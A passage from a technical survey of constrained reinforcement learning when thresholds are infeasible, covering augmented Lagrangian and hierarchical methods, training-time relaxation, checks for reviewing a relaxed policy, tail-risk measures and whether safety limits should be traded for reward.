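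The first iteration gives the same policy as a relaxation cost of 0.5ξ². This is because, when the multipliers start at zero, it maximises the reward minus κ/2 times the squared shortfalls, which is the relaxed problem with α = κ/2. Later iterations remove all of the loosening if the problem is feasible, and otherwise stop at the smallest possible violation.

*Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) proves that this behaviour occurs in convex problems generally, under mild conditions. The iterates converge to solutions of the "closest feasible problem", which minimises the sum of squared violations first and the original objective second. The theorem allows approximate solutions at each iteration if the errors shrink fast enough. It does not cover problems in which the objective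 and the constraints let the solution drift to infinity. This cannot happen in a finite CMDP written in terms of occupancy measures, because its occupancy measures form a bounded set.

The inner maximisation is the harder part for reinforcement learning because the quadratic term makes the objective nonlinear in the occupancy measure. No fixed reward function represents this objective, so a standard algorithm cannot solve the problem in one run. One can still apply a policy gradient method by treating max(0, λ_i + κ(b_i − V_i(π))) as the multiplier and recomputing it as the policy changes.

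Minimising the violation first can sacrifice a lot of reward for a small gain in utility. In an earlier example with a threshold of 60, one policy had utility 49 and reward 80, and another had utility 50 and reward 5. The augmented Lagrangian method would choose the second policy, giving up 75 units of reward for one unit of utility. With a quadratic relaxation cost, the agent would keep the first policy as long as α was below about 3.4.

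### The hierarchical augmented Lagrangian

The smallest total violation can also be a bad compromise between constraints. A driving policy that slightly exceeds its acceleration limit and stops slightly too late for a pedestrian may have a small total violation, but nobody would want it. Andrews and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on imitation learning, therefore rank the constraints. Their method solves three problems in order:

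1. Satisfy the high-priority constraints exactly.
2. Among the policies that do so, minimise the violation of the low-priority constraints.
3. Among those that remain, minimise the original objective, which here is the difference from the expert's actions.

The only change to the algorithm is to give the two groups separate penalty weights, κ_H for high priority and κ_L for low, and let the ratio κ_L/κ_H go to zero. The iterates approach the violations s_H and s_L that minimise κ_L‖s_L‖² + κ_H‖s_H‖². Suppose some policy satisfies the high-priority constraints and misses the others by s. Its weighted violation is κ_L‖s‖², and the minimum cannot be larger, so

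‖s_H‖² ≤ (κ_L/κ_H) ‖s‖².

As the ratio shrinks, the violation of the high-priority constraints approaches zero. The theorem assumes that these constraints are feasible and that the problem is convex in the policy. If all the constraints can be met together, the method solves the original problem. If even the high-priority constraints conflict, the method gives priority to minimizing their violation.

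Andrews and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that drives around a closed track where a pedestrian may suddenly appear. The low-priority constraint capped total acceleration at 2.5, and the high-priority one required the car to brake hard enough to stop in time. The training data were 1,000 trajectories from an imperfect expert that braked at rates between 2 and 3. They trained a neural network with each method and ran each network 2,000 times.

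| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints with equal weight | 14% |
| Hierarchical method | 0% |

With equal weights, the policy broke both constraints, though by less than the expert did. The hierarchical policy exceeded the acceleration limit when necessary and hit no pedestrians. If the runs were independent, zero collisions in 2,000 runs would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%.

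The test supports the ranking idea but covers only one toy problem. The network makes the problem non-convex, so the theorem does not apply. The ratio of the weights fell only from 1/3 to 1/45 over the 15 outer iterations. The constraints applied to the actions predicted at recorded states, but a deployed policy can drift into states the expert never visited. Extending the method to a CMDP would require estimating long-run utilities in every iteration, which this experiment did not involve.

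### Priority orderings and recovery steps

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has methods for objectives with strict priorities. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) study agents that maximise a first reward, then a second among the policies best for the first, and so on. They give value-based and policy-gradient algorithms, prove that these converge to policies optimal in this sense, and use them to impose safety constraints.

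A pure ordering ignores thresholds, however. With S1 first in the monitoring task, the agent would collect a utility of 9.03 at S1, although 7 is enough, and only 0.40 at S2. With a thresholded ordering, the agent stops improving an objective once it reaches its threshold, so it collects 7 at S1 and 3.11 at S2. Thresholds make learning harder, because the best action can depend on how much the agent has already collected. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier approaches to such tasks as heuristics without guarantees, some of which failed to reach the goal state. They propose a projection-based policy optimisation method, but claim only that it has the potential to solve these problems.

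The priority can also depend on the state. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) deals with constraints that must hold at every step. It classifies each state by the worst future violation under the best possible policy. If that violation is zero or less, the state is feasible and the agent maximises return subject to the constraint. Otherwise the agent minimises future violations. This suits a car that is already too close to an obstacle, but it does not resolve a conflict between constraints on long-run averages.

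Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, can temporarily put the constraints ahead of the reward during training. Each update searches for a better policy within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy, and requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit. If no policy in the region qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. A few such steps can bring the policy back within the limit if the problem is feasible, but on an infeasible problem CPO would keep taking them and move towards the lowest cost it can find, whatever the reward.

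Even ordinary CPO updates can break the limit. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bound on the excess cost after an update:

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is now the size of the trust region and ε measures how much the new policy changes the expected cost from a single action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400ε. For costs between 0 and 1, whose discounted total cannot exceed 100, it says nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. Shperberg and colleagues note that CPO often violates its constraints in practice.

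### Relaxing the constraints only during training

Shperberg and colleagues loosen thresholds for a different reason. They assume that the agent can meet the final thresholds but that strict limits during training keep it from learning how. In one of their grid examples, the agent can reach its goal only by crossing five river tiles, and the limit is exactly five. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, both learned to stay at the start. When the limit started higher and tightened gradually, both learned to cross.

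CLiC starts with a loosened constraint limit and tightens it during training, following one of three fixed schedules or an adaptive one. Halfway through training, the exponential schedule has 38% of the initial loosening left, the linear one 50% and the cosine one 71%. The adaptive schedule tightens the limit only after the policy has settled and meets the current limit. If the policy settles above the limit, the algorithm adds noise to encourage exploration.

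A fixed schedule can make the result worse. In a second grid, the limit allowed one river tile and a dry route existed. Both algorithms found the dry route when they trained on the strict limit throughout, but with the fixed schedules they learned to cross the water and kept doing so. Training with the adaptive schedule led to the dry route.

On three simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, CLiC's adaptive schedule raised the return by 40% to 900% over PPO-Lagrangian and by 15% to 80% over CPO. The PPO-Lagrangian policies met the final limits with and without CLiC, while the CPO policies violated them either way. The return rose in every task, though the largest percentages probably reflect very low baseline returns.

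CLiC does not help if the final thresholds are infeasible, because training ends with the same impossible problem. But it is worth trying before permanently loosening a threshold, since a strict limit that blocks exploration can look just like an infeasible one. The tightest limit met under the adaptive schedule is also a useful estimate of what the agent can attain.

### Leaving the threshold open

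Some methods train one policy for many thresholds. The constrained decision transformer, introduced in 2023, is a sequence model that learns from recorded trajectories and takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. The user can change the targets without retraining, which is convenient when limits change often, but the model can meet the targets reliably only if the recorded data contain similar behaviour. If the two targets cannot be met together, the policy will miss at least one, and the user has to measure the outcome to find out which.

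In other cases the threshold is a fact about the environment that the agent can observe. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages recent observations of the threshold, then adds a margin for uncertainty to protect safety or subtracts it to encourage exploration. Over T episodes, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation grow roughly as √T. The analysis assumes that some policy exceeds the estimated thresholds with room to spare, so SPOT does not address thresholds that no policy can meet.

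### Matching the method to the problem

None of the experiments described here compares relaxation at a stated cost with MetaL or the hierarchical method on the same tasks, so the choice depends mainly on what the thresholds mean and what the user can specify.

| Situation | Suitable method | What the user supplies | Result if the thresholds are infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds are guesses and reward matters | Relaxation at a stated cost | A relaxation cost h | Loosened thresholds at which marginal gain equals marginal cost |
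| Each unit of shortfall has a known price | Linear penalty on the shortfall | The price | The best reward after paying for the shortfall |
| One soft constraint, many tasks and no known price | MetaL | Initial and meta-level step sizes | A policy for the penalty at which training settles |
| All thresholds are obligations of similar importance | Augmented Lagrangian | Comparable units and a penalty weight | The smallest total violation, then the best reward |
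| Some constraints outrank others | Hierarchical augmented Lagrangian or a thresholded priority ordering | A ranking | High-priority constraints met if possible, others missed by as little as possible |
| Thresholds are attainable but hard to learn | Relaxation only during training | A safe training environment and a schedule | No solution |
| Limits change after training | Threshold-conditioned policy | Data that cover many limits | A policy that misses at least one target |
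| The agent can observe the thresholds | SPOT | Repeated observations | No guarantee |

Minimal violation is better than relaxation at a stated cost when higher reward cannot justify missing a threshold. For example, a hospital that has promised several wards minimum staffing levels should not cut staffing further below those minimums to save money. The user also does not have to set an exchange rate between reward and utility, although the result still depends on the units of the constraints. A quadratic relaxation cost with a very large α gives nearly the same policy, so a user with code for relaxation can approximate minimal violation without a new algorithm.

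Strict priority is the better choice when the constraints differ in kind, as pedestrian safety and passenger comfort do. Any finite penalty for relaxing the safety constraint would let the agent give up some safety in return for enough comfort. Strict priority works poorly when the top constraint's threshold is a guess, because the agent will sacrifice everything below that constraint to meet it. A designer can also combine the two approaches by keeping the safety constraints fixed and relaxing only the rest, as described earlier.

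## Checking a relaxed policy before accepting it

The person who approves a trained policy may see only its reward and its constraint violation, and the violation can be misleading after relaxation. Ding and colleagues state their convergence theorems in terms of the relaxed thresholds, so a policy that meets those thresholds has zero violation however far it falls short of the original ones. In the monitoring task with α = 0.1, the first utility settles at 2, which is 5 units below the nominal threshold of 7, but its violation of the relaxed threshold is zero.

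The notation adds another trap. In the theory, V_g1 is the utility minus its nominal threshold, so any value of zero or more is acceptable. In the monitoring experiments, the same symbol stands for the raw utility, which has to reach 7. A reader who mixed up the two would take a value of 2 for a surplus of 2. A report for approval should therefore give every threshold in plain units, as in this hand calculation for the monitoring task:

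| | First constraint | Second constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal threshold | 7.00 | 9.00 |
| Relaxed threshold | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| Average utility | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| Shortfall from relaxed threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall from nominal threshold | 5.00 (71%) | 4.17 (46%) |
| Smallest relaxation (Euclidean norm) | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Multiplier | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Marginal relaxation cost | 1.00 | 0.83 |

### Measure the nominal constraints on fresh episodes

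Training logs are a poor source for the utilities in this table because they mix episodes from many earlier policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many trajectories, and estimates it from separate evaluation runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each finished policy for 100 new episodes, each with a new environment layout.

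The evaluation used the policy's mean action instead of sampling actions. This is reasonable if the deployed agent will also use the mean action, but a relaxed CMDP may need a stochastic policy. For example, the monitoring policy that meets thresholds of 4.15 and 6.62 goes from S0 to S1 with probability 0.27. If the evaluator always takes the likelier action, the agent goes to S2 every time, and the first utility drops to 3.33.

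The evaluation must also use the same discounting as the threshold. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted total is 2.5 with γ = 0.99.

Each estimate of a constraint's value needs a standard error. At an exact solution, the value of a binding constraint equals its relaxed threshold, so about half of all estimates will fall slightly below the threshold by chance. A shortfall of less than two standard errors is therefore weak evidence of a fault. If the relaxed threshold will be promised to someone, it is safer to train with a slightly stricter one.

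### Separate necessary from optional loosening

The next step is to compare the relaxation with the smallest one possible, which the feasibility test supplies. In the monitoring task, the nominal thresholds require 14.5 units of time at S1 and S2, and the relaxed policy spends 6.03 there. No policy could provide 4.83 of the missing 8.47 units. The relaxed policy spends the other 3.64 at S0, which raises the reward from 0.33 to 3.97. The approver can then judge whether that increase justifies the avoidable 3.64 units of relaxation.

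When no model is available, a training run with a very large α gives an estimate of the smallest possible relaxation, but poor training can make the estimate too large. If the final relaxation is smaller than the estimate, the estimate was wrong.

### Test the balance between gain and cost

At the equilibrium, ∇h(ξ) + λ = 0, so under a quadratic cost each multiplier equals 2αx_i. If the two values differ by more than a few per cent, training has probably not finished, unless a cap on the relaxation is binding.

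A gap of zero proves much less. ResPG-PD starts with no relaxation and multipliers of zero, so it passes the test before training begins. Code that sets x_i = λ_i/(2α) passes at every step by construction. The theorem of Ding and colleagues also requires λ to be a true multiplier for the relaxed problem, and this has to be tested separately.

Suppose someone submits a monitoring policy with utilities of 4 and 6.5, multipliers of 0.6 and 0.5, and α = 0.1. The relaxations are 3 and 2.5, so the marginal costs equal the multipliers, and the policy meets its relaxed thresholds. The policy is still not a solution, because at those multipliers a step at S0 is worth 1, while a step at S1 or S2 is worth 0.6. An agent retrained with the multipliers held fixed would return to S0 at every opportunity and raise its reward from 0.58 to 4.91.

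Retraining with fixed multipliers is a good general test. If the combined value V_r + Σ_i λ_i V_i rises noticeably, the reviewer should reject the run. Otherwise, either the policy is close to optimal for those multipliers or the learner is stuck. The result also bounds the loss, because the dual function D_h(λ) is never below the best attainable objective. For the submitted policy, D_h is 0.79 and the objective is −0.94, so the loss is at most 1.73. The actual loss is 0.68.

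### Repeat with other seeds and nearby costs

Averages over seeds can hide a failed run. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if, for every seed, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of no more than 25. On a simulated walking task, their own method, OQ-SAC, averaged 10.7 on this measure over five seeds, but one seed reached 28.3, so they did not count it as safe. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 15 and 18 on two other locomotion tasks, but at least one of its three seeds failed on each. The seed that produced the policy to be deployed matters most for approval. The other seeds show whether the training procedure can be trusted to produce another like it.

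Comparing runs at nearby values of α provides a further check. As α rises, the exact solution's reward and sum of squared relaxations cannot increase. If either is higher in the run with the larger α, at least one of the runs has not reached its optimum.

The reviewer can also score each policy under a neighbouring value of α. In the monitoring task, the policy trained at α = 0.12 scores −0.38 under α = 0.10, compared with −0.26 for the policy trained at 0.10. If the 0.12 policy had scored higher, the 0.10 policy could not have been optimal.

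### Look at the spread over episodes

A CMDP constrains an average, so a policy can meet its thresholds and still perform very badly in some episodes. The two optimal policies for the monitoring task with α = 0.1 have the same averages but different spreads. One policy visits S1 only when the agent starts there, so the first utility is zero in two thirds of episodes and has a standard deviation of 3.27. The other visits S1 regularly, which gives a standard deviation of 0.91. None of the earlier checks distinguishes between the two policies.

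Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the worst tail of such a distribution. For costs, CVaR at the 10% level is the average over the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100. For a utility, CVaR averages the lowest tenth instead.

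In tests of five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, costs had large tails, with CVaR 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO had a mean cost within the budget, at 19, but its CVaR was 139. Its return was just 2.9, while three of the other algorithms had returns above 25 on the same task.

At the 10% level, the CVaR of a non-negative cost is at most ten times the mean, so keeping the mean at or below 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. But reaching so low a mean may sacrifice most of the reward. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on navigation tasks with many hazards. On the main task, none of their settings brought CVaR within the budget. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. On two locomotion tasks, several methods controlled the tail without losing the return, including ordinary multiplier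 methods with a lower cost target, though those had only one seed each.

They suggest that the difference depends on how often an episode can be both safe and rewarding. On one navigation task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were both. This is an association across eight tasks, and it coincides with the split between navigation and locomotion. Still, the share of episodes within the limit and the return of those episodes are easy to report and help show whether a stricter limit is realistic.

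Even 100 episodes provide little information about rare events. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not appearing in that sample.

### Constraints on the tail or on single steps

If the spread is unacceptable, the constraint itself may have to change. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) constrains CVaR over individual time steps instead of episode totals. The method adds one auxiliary variable per constraint. Once these variables are fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with altered utilities, so the same relaxation would apply. On four navigation tasks, the resulting policies had zero cost in the last ten evaluation episodes. They earned less reward than an unconstrained agent on three of the tasks, in one case 2.58 compared with 24.29.

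Ten episodes are too few to show whether the tail is safe. A policy that fails in a tenth of its episodes has a 35% chance of completing ten without a failure. The navigation costs were also either 0 or 1 at each step. If a share p of steps is unsafe, and p is below the CVaR level β, the CVaR is p/β, so limiting it is the same as setting a stricter limit on the average. But for a quantity that varies by degree, such as speed, the per-step CVaR distinguishes a few very fast steps from many slightly fast ones.

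A constraint on the highest cost in a trajectory suits cases where a single large violation would be catastrophic. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that strong duality can fail for such constraints, even in a two-state problem with a strictly feasible policy. When it fails, the test with ∇h(ξ) + λ is no longer justified. Their method instead minimises the larger of the scaled loss of reward and the excess over the limit. With a suitable scale, the solution exceeds the limit by at most a chosen ε, but only if some policy can meet the limit.

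Another option is to check actions at run time, because a policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. The controller in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts each proposed action to keep the immediate cost below a limit, which it derives from the remaining budget, remaining time and context.

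### Failure signs

The following signs should delay approval until someone has explained them.

| Sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier is still climbing | Training stopped early, the update uses nominal thresholds, or the thresholds are infeasible even at their caps | Check the update rule, test feasibility at the caps, then train longer |
| A relaxation is at its cap | The cap is stricter than the relaxation cost | Decide whether to keep the cap, using the multiplier as its price in reward |
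| Only one constraint has loosened | A linear cost, mismatched units, or one constraint that is much harder than the rest | Check the scales, then try a quadratic cost or weights |
| A constraint has loosened although all were attainable | A quadratic cost, which makes small relaxations almost free, or noisy estimates | Add a linear term to the cost, or fix the threshold |
| The policy changes sharply between checkpoints | Multipliers that react too slowly or too strongly | Damp the updates and evaluate several checkpoints |
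| The average is acceptable but some episodes are very bad | The constraint covers only the average | Constrain the tail or single steps, or reject the policy |

A reviewer who sees only the final policy can easily miss oscillation, because that policy may come from a good point in the cycle. Evaluating the last ten checkpoints on the same episodes would reveal it. *CSPO* proposes three measures for the whole training run: how often the policy violates the constraint, how quickly it recovers, and how much reward it keeps while recovering.

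The usual remedies change how the multiplier reacts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a slow reaction leads to violations and an aggressive one to excessive caution. It recommends the PID method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which also responds to the current violation and its rate of change. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. CSPO strengthens the correction during a violation, especially where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy.

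PID control and CSPO don't make an impossible threshold attainable. The integral part of a PID controller is the ordinary multiplier update, so it would still grow without limit if the threshold could not be met, and CSPO's analysis assumes strict feasibility. In a relaxed run, both methods should therefore use the relaxed thresholds. Giving each state its own multiplier can make oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a multiplier network may penalise safe areas near a hazard or lose penalties that still apply.

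### Should safety limits be for sale?

Even if a run passes every check, one can object that a limit gives no protection if enough reward can override it. In the monitoring task, doubling the reward for each step at S0 has the same effect on the solution as halving α. The first relaxed threshold drops from 2 to 1.45, although neither S1 nor the need to monitor it has changed. If the thresholds protect people, those people lose protection only because breaking the limit now earns more reward.

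The main reply to the worry that relaxing a limit leaves people unprotected is that an infeasible limit does not protect them either. In the monitoring task with nominal thresholds, the standard method ends up switching between two policies. If training stops during one phase, the first utility is 0.33 instead of 7, and if it stops during the other, the second utility is 0.40 instead of 9. Who is left unprotected therefore depends on when training stops. Relaxation produces explicit thresholds and trade-offs that a reviewer can inspect and reject.

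Relaxing the limits is reasonable for service levels, energy budgets and other thresholds that began as guesses. But an infeasible safety limit can protect people very well if everyone treats it as a reason not to run the system. Relaxing it removes that warning unless the approval report includes a clear statement that the original limits could not be met.

Inspecting a relaxed policy before accepting it is not enough when the possible harm is catastrophic, because inspection cannot undo an accident that has already happened. An accident with a cost of 100 that happens once in 1,000 episodes adds only 0.1 to the average, so a relaxation cost based on the average barely reflects it. Yang and colleagues treat requirements such as collision avoidance as part of the task, "immutable by human design". The optimiser's constraint must not be weaker than the real one at the current step, and loosening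 a collision limit breaks this rule. If the limit is infeasible, the system has to have better brakes, lower speeds or a narrower range of operating conditions.

Replacing a constraint with a linear penalty also fails for legal limits, because the user has no authority to decide how much reward justifies a violation. A company cannot comply with a legal limit on emissions by subtracting a penalty from a training objective. However, a linear cost can represent a law that lets companies buy emissions permits at a known price.

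Finally, the person who sets h may not be the one affected by the loosened constraints, and the loosening can be uneven, as it was in the federated-learning experiments. A total relaxation cost can look modest even if most of it falls on a few people. Publishing each group's relaxed threshold shows the burden but gives the group no say in it. The people affected, or someone who represents them, would need the power to set caps or reject the policy.
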